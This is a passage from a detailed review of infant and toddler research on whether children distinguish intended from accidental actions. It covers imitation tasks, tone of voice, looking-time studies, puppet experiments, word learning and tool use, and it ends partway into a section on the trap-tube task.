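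The 14-month-olds' results were weaker than the 17-month-olds', though the two groups should have done about equally well if hearing the valence were enough. Jarrett notes in the BPS Research Digest that the two tones do not correspond simply to approval and disapproval, which might explain why only the older toddlers could interpret them. The age difference is only slight evidence against the valence account, because it almost vanished when the comparison used the part each toddler tried first.

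For most everyday accidents the two accounts make the same prediction. The table shows what they predict in four less ordinary situations.

| What the toddler sees | Valence account | Intention account |
|---|---|---|
| An intended and an accidental action, with equally pleasant markers | Copies both equally | Copies the intended action more |
| The same odd action, done with a laugh or with "oops!" | Copies more after the laugh | Copies more after the laugh |
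| An adult who tries and fails, then either scowls or keeps a neutral face | Is warier of the toy after the scowl | Is more likely to complete the action after the scowl |
| An intended action that makes a second adult angry | Copies less, even after that adult has gone | Has no reason to think the action was a mistake |

### Two equally pleasant tones

Sakkalou tested the first situation. A Greek speaker recorded "Nato" and "Ochi" many times, keeping her voice between neutral and positive. She aimed for a pitch that rose and fell for intended actions and one that only rose for accidents. Twenty adults rated 40 of the recordings, first for how positive or negative they sounded and then for how intentional or accidental. Sakkalou chose two recordings the adults had rated equally positive and added them to the films of a hand working the toys.

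Nineteen toddlers of about 18 months watched the films and then tried the toys. They did the intended action on 72.09% of turns and the accidental one on 69.26%, not a reliable difference (*p* = 0.59). The 17-month-olds who heard the earlier recordings had done so on 79% and 53% of turns. The main change was therefore that toddlers copied the accidental action much more often once it no longer came with an unpleasant sound. The valence account predicts this, particularly if toddlers respond mainly to unpleasant signals.

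The small sample of nineteen children doesn't account for the result. Given the spread of the scores, a 95% confidence interval for the gap can reach no higher than about 16 percentage points. The 17-month-olds' gap was 26 points, and the drop between experiments is more than twice its largest possible standard error. Something about the new films made the task harder, but Sakkalou had changed more than the valence, so valence may not be the reason.

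She had meant to vary mainly the contour of the pitch and keep its level and range similar. But in the recordings she used, the intended marker averaged 336 Hz and lasted 0.77 seconds, while the accidental one averaged 427 Hz and lasted 1.12 seconds. The accidental marker was about four semitones higher, and its pitch range was two and a half times as wide. In her earlier experiments, the accidental marker had been the lower and shorter of the two. Toddlers who expected accidents to sound low and abrupt could have failed this test because the cue was reversed, even if they understood accidents.

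The two tones may also have differed in how excited they sounded, since a calm voice and a thrilled one can be equally pleasant. Sakkalou cites the psychologist Klaus Scherer and his colleagues, who link overall pitch level with the speaker's arousal and pitch contour with the speaker's attitude.

Another fault is that both chosen recordings were of the word "Nato", whereas each child in every earlier version had heard two different words. Sakkalou cites a study by Margaret Friend (2001) suggesting that at around 16 months, when children are building a vocabulary, they attend more to a message's words than to its tone. A child listening for words would have heard the adult say the same thing twice. Sakkalou considers this one of the likelier reasons for the result. Using two words, swapped between children as in the live Greek experiment, would have avoided the problem.

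The ratings are unclear as well. Sakkalou first gives the positivity of both tones as 2.5 out of 5 and later describes it as close to 5, the maximum. The tones could have matched at either level, but the level matters because a toddler who hears real delight after an accident might reasonably suppose the adult was glad to have done it. She also says adults heard the tones as highly intentional and highly accidental, but gives no figures for this pair.

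Sakkalou rightly concludes that the experiment can't settle the question. It does weaken the idea that toddlers learned what to do from the toys' responses, since the toys again responded only to the intended action. If that feedback alone had produced the earlier preference, it should have produced one here too, unless the accidental tone was drawing toddlers the other way.

### Jokes and mistakes

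An adult who puts her boots on her hands as a joke is doing the wrong thing on purpose. *Do the wrong thing* (Hoicka and Gattis, 2008) compared such jokes with mistakes. *Did you mean to do that?* (Reschke, Walle and Dukes, 2020) describes one example from the study, in which the adult brushed her teeth with the wrong end of a toothbrush. *Little comedians* (2008), a blog post about the study, reports that children aged 25 months and over copied the wrong action more when the researcher laughed as she did it, and corrected it more when she said "oops!".

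Hoicka and Gattis see this as a step towards understanding that actions can be intentional even when they are wrong. However, laughter is pleasant and "oops!" usually isn't, so the valence account explains the copying equally well. The corrections are slightly harder to explain this way. A child who merely disliked the sound could put the toothbrush down, whereas one who turns it round seems to have considered what the adult was trying to do. But two-year-olds already know how to use a toothbrush, so a child who only wanted to avoid the wrong end could use the right one.

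Neither account easily explains why the blog post reports the difference only for children of 25 months and over. Infants can hear whether a voice is pleasant long before that age, and toddlers as young as 14 months distinguished "There!" from "Woops!" The familiar objects may have made the task harder, because a child has to set aside a habit before copying someone who uses a toothbrush backwards.

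Hoicka and Wang (2011), in *Fifteen-month-old infants match vocal cues to intentional actions*, tested younger children using only positive vocal sounds. An actor made either a humorous or a sweet sound and then did either a humorous or a sweet action. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect, and these 15-month-olds looked longer when the sound and the action did not match. A child who sorted voices only into good and bad could not have noticed the mismatch.

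The effect disappeared when one person made the sound and another did the action. If the infants had only learned that silly noises go with silly actions, this change should not have mattered much. They seem to have treated the voice as information about what that particular person would do next. This is close to reading an intention, but both actions were deliberate, so the infants did not have to recognise an accident. The study also makes it less likely that Sakkalou's 18-month-olds failed because two pleasant tones sound alike to toddlers. However, the tones in her study may have been more alike than those of a joke and an endearment.

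By the age of two, children also respond differently to pretending and joking, though both are deliberate play. Hoicka and Martin (2016), in *Two-Year-Olds Distinguish Pretending and Joking*, found that 72 two-year-olds protested more at jokes than at pretending. This difference appeared after the adult had been pretending or acting literally, but not after she had been joking, presumably because another joke was then less surprising. A general liking for cheerful adults would not produce that pattern. However, these children were at least several months older than those in the toy experiments and may have learned a great deal in between.

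### When an adult tries and fails

Reschke and colleagues tested how an unpleasant expression affects what toddlers do when, as with the stuck lid, the adult is displeased but means what she does. An experimenter tried three times to do something with an object, such as pull a toy dumbbell apart, and failed each time. After each attempt, she clicked her tongue, scowled and sighed with half of the toddlers, and kept a neutral face and stayed silent with the rest. The toddlers then had 20 seconds with the object. They had never seen the action completed, so those who completed it had either worked out what she wanted or found it by playing.

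The 18-month-olds completed the action on about 71% of trials after the frustrated attempts and 36% after the neutral ones. The valence account predicts the opposite, because the scowl should put toddlers off. The 15-month-olds showed no reliable difference (46% and 36%). There were 20 toddlers of each age, so only about ten of each age saw each version. A direct test of whether the two ages responded differently was not significant (*p* = 0.12), so it is too early to say that the ability appears between 15 and 18 months.

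The valence account could still hold if the scowl put toddlers off the failed movement rather than the object. A child who avoids letting one hand slip off a dumbbell may end up pulling with both. Reschke and colleagues scored whether toddlers completed the action, and this alone can't show whether they were also avoiding the failed version. But in an earlier study by Meltzoff with similar objects, toddlers who had seen no demonstration produced the actions only about 20% of the time, so avoiding the failed movement would have to lead toddlers to the intended action unusually often.

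The researchers raise two more objections themselves. One is that the frustrated face may have held the toddlers' attention better. They reply that the 18-month-olds were equally quick to produce the action in both versions, but this is weak evidence, since a child can attend more closely without acting sooner. The other objection is that the click and the sigh may have helped simply because the neutral version was silent. They accept that answering this would require a neutral version with matching sounds.

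The 15-month-olds' timing suggests that they responded differently. When they completed the action, they took 7.0 seconds to begin it after the frustrated attempts and 3.6 seconds after the neutral ones. This delay looks like the ordinary caution that infants show after any unpleasant expression. Younger toddlers may mainly hear that something is unpleasant, while older ones may be able to use the same expression to work out what the adult was trying to do.

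Seeing an attempt fail can also show younger toddlers what an action is for. In *The effect of the model's presence and of negative evidence*, Király (2009) found that 14-month-olds copied an adult's use of a tool even when nothing explained it, but were more likely to do so after seeing a failed attempt that made the reason for the tool clear. These toddlers were judging which action served the goal, as the intention account requires, although they had more evidence than a tone of voice.

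### When someone else is angry

*Emotional Eavesdropping* used intended actions that had nothing wrong with them except that another adult objected. An experimenter calmly showed 18-month-olds what to do with three toys, such as pressing a buzzer with a stick. After two demonstrations, a second woman came in, watched the third and reacted for about seven seconds, either angrily ("That's aggravating!") or in a matter-of-fact voice. She then stayed silent and kept her face neutral while the toddler had a turn. Repacholi and Meltzoff counted how many of the three actions each toddler copied, in one experiment with 96 toddlers and another with 72.

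| The second woman | First experiment (out of 3) | Second experiment (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Had been angry, and her face was visible | 1.69 | 1.67 |
| Had been neutral, and her face was visible | 2.28 | 2.33 |
| Had been angry, but had left the room (first) or turned her back (second) | 2.78 | 2.71 |

The anger deterred toddlers only while the woman could see them. This is hard to explain if toddlers simply associate an unpleasant sound with the action before it, because the same outburst followed the action in both cases. The toddlers had not caught her bad mood either. They showed no more distress during the angry exchanges than during the neutral ones, and those who had seen her leave the room were as cheerful on their turn as those who had seen her neutral.

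Repacholi and Meltzoff think it unlikely that the toddlers had forgotten the adult's anger once her face was out of sight, because in another study 14-month-olds remembered for an hour which of two objects had upset an adult. They also checked whether her face had distracted the toddlers from the toys, but in the second experiment every group spent far longer looking at the toy than at her. They prefer the explanation that the toddlers expected her to get angry again if she saw them do the same thing. They acknowledge that the toddlers may have reacted to the direction she was facing without thinking about what she could see.

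Slightly younger infants behave similarly. In *Infant, control thyself* (2014), Repacholi, Meltzoff and colleagues repeated the procedure with 150 infants aged 15 months. The angry woman left, turned her back, read a magazine or looked towards the infant. The infants hesitated to copy the action when she was facing them.

These experiments rule out the simplest valence account, but they do not show that toddlers recognise accidents. The experimenter plainly meant to press the buzzer, and the toddlers took into account another person's likely reaction. This suggests another explanation for the "Whoops!" results. A toddler may not copy the accidental action because the adult sounded unhappy about it and is still sitting there. In all the Cardiff experiments, the experimenter stayed beside the child during the child's turn.

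Researchers could test this explanation by having the demonstrator leave the room before the child's turn. A toddler who only wanted to avoid displeasing her should copy the accident as readily as the intended action, while one who thought she had slipped would still have a reason not to copy the accident. Her absence might also reduce copying in general, since Király's 14-month-olds copied more when the demonstrator was present, but that should affect both actions.

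### Surprise and attention

Toddlers might also leave out an accident because they don't remember it well. A sudden "Woops!" could interrupt a child who is still taking in what the adult just did, while a calm "There!" would not. On this account, any surprising exclamation would have this effect, whatever the adult intended and however pleasant her voice was.

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about another well-known case of selective copying, in which 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her head. According to *Beyond Rational Imitation*, 69% of infants copied the head touch when her hands were free, but only 21% did when her hands were occupied. Gergely, Bekkering and Király, who reported this in 2002, called it rational imitation. In their view, infants inferred that the adult must have had a reason to use her head when she could have used her hands.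 When her hands were occupied, the infants could do just as well with their own free hands.

Other researchers have proposed simpler explanations. Paulus and colleagues suggest that watching an action automatically activates the infant's own ability to do it, so that infants copy what their bodies can easily reproduce. Beisert and colleagues argue that the unusual sight of an adult with her hands occupied distracted the infants from what she did with her head. Here, as with "Woops!", the researchers changed what the adult seemed to have in mind by changing what the child saw or heard, and this may also have affected the child's attention.

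The memory explanation does not fit the other results very well. Sakkalou's equally pleasant accidental tone was long and rose to a peak of 842 Hz, so it should have been at least as disruptive as the earlier one, but toddlers copied the accident about as often as the intended action. The seven-second outburst in *Emotional Eavesdropping* was a much bigger interruption, and the toddlers still copied nearly everything once the woman had gone. But they had already seen two calm demonstrations by then, which would have protected their memory of the action.

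Attention could also work in the opposite way, through stimulus enhancement, with the more striking marker drawing the child to its part of the toy. The equal-valence experiment gives this some support. Adding up the turns shows that toddlers started with the intended action on only about 40% of them and with the accidental one on about 60%. With the earlier recordings, the 17-month-olds had started with the intended action on 58% of turns. In each experiment, toddlers tended to start with whichever part had gone with the higher and longer sound.

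The averages can't show whether this reversal is reliable, and two experiments could easily agree by chance. If it is real, it would explain why the toys' feedback produced no preference for the intended action in the equal-valence experiment. It would also mean that Sakkalou had removed the difference in valence but added a pull towards the accident, so toddlers who understood the tones might have seemed not to. But attraction to a striking sound can't explain why toddlers ignored an angry woman's outburst as soon as she turned her back, or why 15-month-olds cared whether the same person made the sound and did the action.

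### The missing comparison

The strongest evidence against a simple valence rule comes from tasks other than the two-action toy experiments. At 18 months, toddlers can use a frustrated expression to work out what someone was trying to do, and can take account of whether a previously angry person is facing them. They are unlikely to lose these abilities when an adult says "Woops!" over a toy. But the toy experiments do not require these abilities, and both the valence account and the attention account can explain the preference for the intended action more simply than an account in which toddlers read intentions.

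An experiment that reversed the usual pairing of tone and intention would be more informative than one that made the tones equal. The adult could spin the wheel on purpose with a weary sigh, then catch the lever by accident and give a cheerful "Oh!". Toddlers who follow emotion should choose the lever, and those who follow intention should choose the wheel. However, a toddler might understand that the adult hit the lever by accident and still copy it because she seemed pleased with the result. A neutral "Oh" would avoid this problem, and the sigh would still make the intended action sound less positive than the accident.

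## Looking times, repeated testing and comparison groups

In an imitation task, a toddler may copy an obvious accident out of curiosity, and can learn which part of the toy to use from how the toy responds. Measuring how long infants look at an event avoids both problems because the child touches nothing. The method also suits younger infants, and Sakkalou turned to it because her 14-month-olds had done less well than older toddlers at imitation.

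### How long infants look

Infants lose interest in a scene they have watched many times, and tend to look longer when it changes in a way that matters to them. Sakkalou describes an experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward in which infants repeatedly watched a hand reach for one of two toys. The toys then swapped places. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the other toy than when it reached to the new place for the same toy. They showed no such difference when a rod reached instead of a hand. Woodward concluded that the infants had seen the hand as reaching for a particular toy.

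Sakkalou applied the same logic to tone of voice. She showed 12 infants of about 14 months a film like her earlier ones, in which a hand did one intended and one accidental action before a puppet appeared. The film played up to ten times. Each infant then saw one test film, without the voice, in which the hand did only one of the actions before the puppet appeared. Half saw the intended action and half saw the accidental one.

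If infants had worked out which action the person intended, and expected that action to produce the puppet, they should have found it odd when the accidental action alone produced it. The looking times fit this prediction. Once the puppet appeared, infants looked for an average of 13.56 seconds if it followed the accidental action and 7.72 seconds if it followed the intended one. Both groups had watched the earlier films for about 23 seconds each time, so one group was not simply more attentive. The test film had no voice, so any real difference must have come from what the infants remembered.

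However, the difference may not be real. The thesis reports it as just significant, but its calculation uses 11 degrees of freedom when 12 infants in two groups leave only 10. With 10, *p* rises from just under 0.05 to about 0.051. That change is trivial, but a result whose significance depends on it is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to nearly 12 seconds.

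Each infant also contributed only one measurement, so a noise that made one child look away early could have shifted the group's average. Sakkalou describes a more robust design by Phillips and colleagues, in which an adult looked at one toy cat with delight and a curtain then opened to show her holding either that cat or another one. The 14-month-olds each saw both endings three times and looked longer when she held the cat she had not admired. Comparing each infant with itself removes the effect of the large differences in how long individual infants look at anything.

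Eleven of Sakkalou's 12 infants watched all ten films, which suggests that most had not yet lost interest when the test began. This makes it harder to interpret longer looking as surprise. She also used eight versions of the films to vary the actions and their order, so the 12 infants could not be divided evenly among them.

Even a solid difference in looking times would not show what the infants had understood. Sakkalou accepts that they may have linked each tone with an action without inferring anything about the person's mind, or noticed that a delightful puppet did not go with an unpleasant sound. She suggests testing eight-month-olds, who are probably less able to infer mental states. If they also looked longer, one of these simpler explanations would be more likely. But if they did not, this would not show that 14-month-olds were making inferences, because the younger infants might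 just have forgotten which tone went with which action. She also suggests repeating the study with two equally pleasant tones, which would address the role of valence more directly.

After the films, each infant received the real toy. Five did the action from the test film, four did the other action and four did both. These counts add up to 13, but there were only 12 infants, so one of the counts must be wrong. Sakkalou did not analyse these responses. The test film had just shown one action making the puppet appear, so an infant who copied it might not have been using the voice.

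### Testing the same infants twice

Sakkalou hoped to link looking with imitation because Sommerville and Woodward had found a similar link in ten-month-olds. As a group, those infants did not distinguish a person's goal from the means of reaching it. But the infants who looked longer when the goal changed were also better at pulling a cloth to get a toy. A group average can hide an ability that only some infants have acquired, and comparing two tests of the same child may reveal it.

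Sakkalou, Ellis-Davies and colleagues (2013), in *Infants show stability of goal-directed imitation*, tested 37 infants at 13 months and again at 14 months. In the 13-month session, an experimenter made a toy animal hop along a board, saying "tat, tat, tat". The animal ended up in a house, on a tower or on the bare board, but the hopping was the same each time. The experimenter's aim seems to be to put the animal in the house when there is one, and just to make it hop when the board is bare.

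The infants' responses followed this pattern, although many copied nothing. The reported proportions correspond to 13 infants who put the animal in the house and 3 who made it hop. With the tower, the numbers were 11 and 4. On the bare board, 7 made it hop and 1 put it at the far end.

The same infants did the live task with the Greek words a month later, at 14 months. They did the intended action on an average of 5.41 of the eight turns (68%) and the accidental one on 5.05 (63%), which was not a reliable preference (*p* = 0.48). The gap was much smaller than the borderline one that Sakkalou had found in 20 infants of this age who watched films. The toys again responded only to the intended action, but this feedback did not produce a preference, and the infants were no more likely to do the intended action on their last turn than on their first.

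Sakkalou and colleagues scored each infant on each task by the share of the infant's copying that followed the apparent goal or the intended action. The table shows how many infants scored above, at or below one half.

| Score with the animals at 13 months | Above half on the voice task at 14 months | Exactly half | Below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above half | 13 | 3 | 5 |
| Exactly half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
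| Below half | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The correlation between the two scores was 0.46, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Scores on one task therefore account for about a fifth of the variation in the other. With 37 infants, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.16 and 0.68.

Because the tasks have different objects, goals and cues, Sakkalou and colleagues conclude that the infants were using a general ability to interpret behaviour in terms of mental states. Any child might want to put something inside a house, for example, but that would not help the child tell one tone of voice from another. This is a good argument against explanations that apply to only one task, but a much weaker one against explanations based on traits that would help an infant with both.

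The researchers checked whether attentiveness explained the infants' scores by measuring how much of each demonstration they watched, and found no relationship. But infants can watch closely and still be unwilling to touch a stranger's toys, which may have affected their scores. Of the 13 infants who scored below half with the animals, 10 had done nothing with them. The published average and spread can be reproduced only if these 10 infants were given zero, the lowest possible score, even though doing nothing gave no evidence of what they understood.

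Excluding those 10 infants, 21 of the remaining 27 scored above half, which leaves little variation to correlate with other measures. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between infants who played with the animals and infants who didn't.

Unwillingness alone does not explain the result, though. A reluctant infant who chose parts at random in the voice task would score about half, and so would an eager one who always did both actions. Infants who had scored above half with the animals averaged 0.59 on the voice task, and the others averaged 0.43. The 0.43 average could be chance (*p* is about 0.06), but the 0.59 is harder to explain that way. A more sociable infant might both join in readily with the animals and care more about how the experimenter sounded. That would produce the correlation without any general understanding of intentions, and a separate measure of sociability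 could test this explanation.

### Other tasks and later talk about the mind

Performance on two tasks doesn't always correlate, even when both depend on reading intentions. Sakkalou and colleagues report that in 2005 the psychologists Kara Olineck and Diane Poulin-Dubois gave 14-month-olds a version of the accident task and the task of completing an adult's failed attempt. Olineck and Poulin-Dubois found no relation between the two, and suggested that the tasks might need different skills, because only the accident task has communicative cues.

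Sakkalou and colleagues disagree, since their own two tasks differed in the same way and still correlated. They suggest that completing a failed action may not require understanding intentions. They cite Huang, Heyes and Charman, who found that infants were as likely to produce the action after seeing only the objects' states before and after it as after watching a failed attempt.

They may be right, but their argument makes a general ability hard to test. A correlation between tasks would count as evidence for the ability, but someone could explain a missing correlation by saying that one of the tasks measured something else. Researchers would need to decide beforehand which tasks measure an understanding of intentions. The wider evidence gives little reason to expect results to correlate across tasks. *Probing the depth of infants’ theory of mind* (Poulin-Dubois and Yott, 2018) discusses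 whether infants attribute mental states to people, and its subtitle refers to "disunity in performance across paradigms".

Olineck and Poulin-Dubois also studied internal state language, the words children use for what people want, feel or think. They followed children into the preschool years and found that early performance on an imitation task predicted the children's later concept of intention. Early internal state language strongly predicted later theory of mind, the understanding that people have beliefs, desires and other mental states.

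These links give the intention account some support, because a toddler's liking for pleasant sounds has no obvious connection with a later concept of intention. But the correlation could have a common cause. Good general language skills, or parents who talk a lot about feelings and plans, might help children with both the early task and the later ones.

### Autistic children and the two-action toys

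Comparing groups of children can show whether selective copying depends on something that differs between them. The New Brunswick researchers gave the two-action task to autistic children and expected them to copy accidental actions as well as intended ones, because autistic children often respond differently to other people's social signals. They compared these children with two groups matched for language comprehension, one of children with developmental delay and one of typically developing children. They also tested younger typically developing toddlers, close in age to those in the 1998 experiment.

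| Group | Number | Average age | Did the intended action | Did the accidental action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 17 | 53 months | 75% | 67% |
| Developmental delay | 6 | 61 months | 79% | 50% |
| Older typically developing | 14 | 40 months | 97% | 52% |
| Younger typically developing | 20 | 16 months | 86% | 43% |

The younger toddlers did the intended action twice as often as the accidental one, much as in the original experiment. Each child had two turns in a row with each toy. If the toddlers had learned a preference from the toys, it should have been stronger on the second turn, but they responded correctly on 44% of first turns and 41% of second turns. A correct response was the intended action alone, or both actions in order if the adult had marked both as intended.

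The autistic children showed no reliable preference for copying intended actions. Most often, they copied both actions in the order shown, doing so on 53% to 62% of turns, depending on the pattern of words. They did both actions about as often after a "Whoops!" as after two intended actions, whereas the other groups did both more often when both were intended. The researchers concluded that the autistic children had not shown that they understood the adult's intentions. Language comprehension did not seem to explain the difference, because it was unrelated to how selectively a child copied.

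There are other ways to read this result. Before the test, the experimenter taught the children to copy two actions in sequence, with verbal instructions and physical help if they needed it. Fourteen of the 17 autistic children learned to do this, but only 5 of the 20 younger toddlers did. In the test, copying an accidental action did not stop a toy from working as long as the child also did the intended one. When both actions were intended, the toy worked only if the child did both in order. Copying everything in order was the only approach that worked with every toy, so a child could have done this even after noticing the accident.

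Age may also matter. The autistic children were on average 13 months older than the older typically developing group. Exact copying was the most common response for between a third and a half of that typically developing group, compared with 10 of the 17 autistic children. The six children with developmental delay were older still and seemed to copy selectively, but this is a very small sample.

The adult had also rehearsed every "accident" and repeated it in the same way on the same toy. An older child who noticed this might have decided, correctly, that she meant to do both actions. The researchers considered a version of this explanation, reasoning that children who thought the accidents were pretend might look and smile at the adult more as they copied them. The autistic children looked and smiled at her less than the others did, but this is a poor guide to what they thought, since many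 autistic people show interest and amusement in less conventional ways.

The researchers suggested that the autistic children copied both actions because the demonstration drew their attention to both parts of the toy. This would explain why they touched both parts, but not why they so often kept to the order shown. The children may also have understood accidents but given little weight to the adult's "Whoops!" as a reason to leave an action out. In earlier experiments, autistic preschoolers completed actions that an adult had tried and failed to do. This may mean they understood what the adult intended, although they could also have discovered the actions by exploring the objects.

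### Accidents without a voice

Ten-month-olds may distinguish some accidents from intended actions without help from an adult's voice. In *Social evaluation of intentional, truly accidental, and negligently accidental helpers and harmers*, Woo, Steckler and colleagues (2017) showed infants a puppet tiger that wanted a toy moose on top of a shelf but could not reach it. A puppet dog then knocked the shelf over, bringing the moose within reach. In the harmful version, the tiger had struggled to put the moose on the shelf, so the same fall undid its work.

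The intentional dog stayed on stage while the tiger struggled, then faced the shelf and pushed it over with its arms. The accidental dog was off stage during the struggle, so it could not have known what the tiger wanted. It came back and looked at a rubber duck in front of the shelf. It then ran straight to the duck and clumsily knocked the shelf with its shoulder on the way. Afterwards, an experimenter who did not know which dog was which held both out, and the infant reached for one.

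Woo and colleagues ran two more experiments with a third kind of dog. It knocked the shelf over in the same clumsy way, but had watched the tiger's struggle and could have foreseen the effect. They call this a negligent accident. Each experiment included 64 infants; half saw the dogs help and half saw them harm.

| The two dogs | When the fall helped | When the fall harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional or accidental | 22 of 32 chose the intentional dog | 23 of 32 chose the accidental dog |
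| Intentional or negligent | 17 of 32 chose the intentional dog | 20 of 32 chose the negligent dog |
| Negligent or accidental | 20 of 32 chose the negligent dog | 23 of 32 chose the accidental dog |

In the first experiment, the infants' preference reversed when the same fall was harmful instead of helpful, so they can't simply have liked one way of moving or the dog they had seen for longer. In the last row, the two dogs moved identically and differed only in whether they had been there to see the struggle, so the comparison isolates what the dog knew. Having seen it made a reliable difference when the fall harmed the tiger but not when it helped. In the middle row, both dogs had seen the struggle but moved differently, and the infants showed no reliable preference. The dog's presence during the struggle seems to have mattered more than its clumsiness.

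These infants were younger than any of those who struggled with the Greek words, but they could see what the dog was after and whether it knew what the tiger wanted. The toy experiments don't provide this kind of evidence. The adult with the wooden box has no separate goal that explains her slip, so the child depends on her voice. The puppet result is therefore consistent with the possibility that 14-month-olds have some idea of an accident but have not yet learned how one sounds.

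The effects are small enough to need caution. The result in the first row, 22 out of 32, only just reaches significance, and would have missed it if one of those 22 infants had chosen differently. Another 47 infants began the first experiment but were excluded, mostly because they fussed or would not choose a puppet. Woo and colleagues suspect that the bang of the falling shelf upset them. They also contrast studies that support the more basic finding that infants prefer helpers with two replication attempts by Salvadori and colleagues. The puppet experiments did not test whether infants who chose between the characters would also leave out accidental actions when copying.

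## What the same signals teach toddlers about words and tools

If toddlers treat accidental actions differently from intended ones, this should affect how they learn about words and tools as well as what they copy. A child who hears a new verb has to decide which of an adult's movements it names, and one who watches someone struggle with a tool can learn from what went wrong.

### Which action the verb names

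An adult says "Let's go twang it" and then does two unfamiliar things to a toy. The child can't tell from the sentence which action is twanging. Tomasello and Barton (1994), in *Learning Words in Nonostensive Contexts*, gave 24-month-olds this problem and made one action look accidental. The children learned the verb as the name of the intended action.

Tomasello and Akhtar (1995) report in *Two-Year-Olds Use Pragmatic Cues to Differentiate Reference to Objects and Actions* that some children saw the intended action first and the accident second, and others saw the reverse. Both groups learned the verb for the intended action, so the order of the actions can't explain the result. With two actions to choose from, children who guessed would be right about half the time.

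A toddler may copy an accident out of curiosity, but one who responds to "twang it" with the accidental action has misunderstood the word. However, Tomasello and Akhtar describe the accident as recognisable by its clumsiness, a clue that the toy experiments tried to remove. The result therefore suggests that toddlers recognise accidents, but does not show that they can do so from tone of voice.

### The object the adult was looking for

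Tomasello and Barton's noun version used rejected objects instead of an accident. An adult said "Let's find the gazzer" and searched among five objects that had no familiar names. With some of the 24-month-olds, she found the right one at once and showed delight. With others, she first picked up two wrong objects and rejected them, showing disappointment. She said nothing during the search, so her expression and behaviour were the only clues. The children learned the word equally well either way. Guessing among the five objects would have been right only a fifth of the time. *Eighteen-month-old children learn words in non-ostensive contexts* (Tomasello, Strosberg and Akhtar, 1996) found the same with 48 children aged 18 months.

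The valence account can explain this result. A child could attach "gazzer" to whichever object pleased the adult without knowing that she had been looking for it, or even what searching is. The child would still have to remember the word while the adult handled two other objects, so recognizing an unhappy voice or face is not enough by itself.

In the object study in *Two-year-olds learn words for absent objects and actions* (Akhtar and Tomasello, 1996), children never saw the adult happily find the toy she had named. The 24-month-olds first learned where several nameless toys were kept. The adult then used a new word to announce that she was going to find one of them, and went to a toy barn, which turned out to be locked. The children did not see the toy again until they had to pick it out from the others, but they still chose correctly.

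The action study worked similarly. The children already knew that a particular prop went with a particular action, such as catapulting a toy character. The adult said "Let's meek Ernie" and took out the prop, but couldn't find Ernie and so never did the action. When she later asked the children to meek a different character, they did the action she had planned.

In both studies, the children could not have matched the word with something the adult was pleased to find or do. But they could have matched it with the barn or the prop and then remembered what usually went with that, which would take a good memory but no understanding of the adult's plan.

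### Novelty and attention

Toddlers may also learn a word for an object simply because the object stands out. This objection arose from a study by Akhtar, Carpenter and Tomasello, *The role of discourse novelty in early word learning*. Two adults and a 24-month-old played with three nameless objects, and the child played with a fourth while the adults were away. The adults then saw all four together, became excited and said a new word. The children took the word to name the fourth object, which was new to the adults but not to the children. Akhtar and colleagues concluded that the children had considered what was new to the adults.

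Samuelson and Smith (1998), in *Memory and attention make smart word learning*, repeated the procedure with 48 children between 18 and 28 months, but changed the physical setting for the fourth object instead of having the adults leave. The results were similar. Samuelson and Smith argue that children remember an object better, and attend to it more, when they have met it in distinctive circumstances. If so, the adults' absence could have had its effect just by making the fourth object's circumstances unusual.

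This was a fair challenge, but it showed only that a change of setting can produce the result, not that it did so in the original study. Diesendruck, Markson and colleagues (2004), in *Two-year-olds' sensitivity to speakers' intent*, tested the two explanations against each other with 72 two-year-olds. An object stood out because its context had changed, either on purpose or by accident. The children learned the word for that object only when the change was intentional. If attention were all that mattered, they should have learned it after an accidental change too.

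Diesendruck and colleagues also had someone who knew nothing about the earlier events name the object. The children did not learn the word for the highlighted object from this person either, though the object should have been just as memorable whoever named it. This makes it less likely that the accident simply distracted the children and weakened their memory of the object, as a sudden "Woops!" might in the toy experiments. The children seem to have kept track of whose behaviour they were interpreting, like the 15-month-olds who linked a funny voice with a funny action only when both came from the same person.

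Novelty remains a plausible explanation for some other results. In the first of Tomasello and Akhtar's two experiments, an adult said "Modi!" just as a strange object went down a chute or flew off a catapult. The 36 children, who were about 27 months old, had to decide whether the word named the object or the action. Some had already spent two minutes playing with the object in other ways, so only the action was new. Others had already seen the action done with familiar objects, so only the object was new. The children who heard "Modi!" learned it as the name of whatever was new. But that object or action was new to the children as well as to the conversation, so Samuelson and Smith's explanation would predict the same result.

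The second experiment varied what the adult did before she said the word. Children learned the word as a name for the action when she got ready for the child to do it, and as a name for the object when she made no preparations. Novelty doesn't explain this difference, although her preparations may have drawn the children's attention to the apparatus.

Researchers also disagree about the reason for a simpler habit: when children hear an unknown word, they pick the object that has no name yet. Bleijlevens and Behne (2024) describe three explanations: children may avoid giving an object two names, they may reason that the speaker would have used the familiar name if she had meant the familiar object, or they may just be attracted to new things. This habit would not have helped children identify the gazzer, since none of the five objects had a name.

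The explanations may be compatible. Levine (2017) accepts that association helps children start learning words but argues that it can't by itself explain vocabulary growth. *How toddlers learn verbs* (2015) describes a model in which children rely first on what they perceive, then on social information and finally on language itself. But age alone can't settle Samuelson and Smith's disagreement with Diesendruck and colleagues, because both teams tested two-year-olds.

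### A failed reach and a rake

A mistake with a tool can be useful because it shows the child what the tool is for. Fagard, Rat-Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn*, review their own experiments in which a toy lay out of reach to one side of a rake. In one study, none of the 14- and 16-month-olds used the rake to get the toy without help, and even at 22 months only about 30% of attempts succeeded. Watching an adult do it made no difference before 18 months.

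Fagard and colleagues then added a failure to the demonstration. They tested 70 infants aged 16 months in five groups of 14. For one group, the experimenter stretched her arm towards a toy car, said "I can't get it", and then used the rake. These infants used the rake on the car more often than those in any other group, including those who had seen the ordinary demonstration. The scoring gave credit for bringing the rake to the toy, so some infants may still have failed to get the car.

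Two of the other groups tested simpler explanations. In one, a hidden magnet made the car move before the demonstration, which drew attention to the car without showing that anyone wanted it. In the other, the experimenter stretched her arm towards an empty place. Neither worked as well as the failed reach, so the infants probably benefited from seeing what she was trying to get.

### The trap tube

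Older children can also learn how not to use a tool. In the trap-tube task, a child uses a stick to push a toy out of a clear horizontal tube. The toy sits to one side of a hole in the tube's floor, which leads to a closed compartment. Pushing from the end nearer the toy drops it into this trap, so the child has to push from the farther end.

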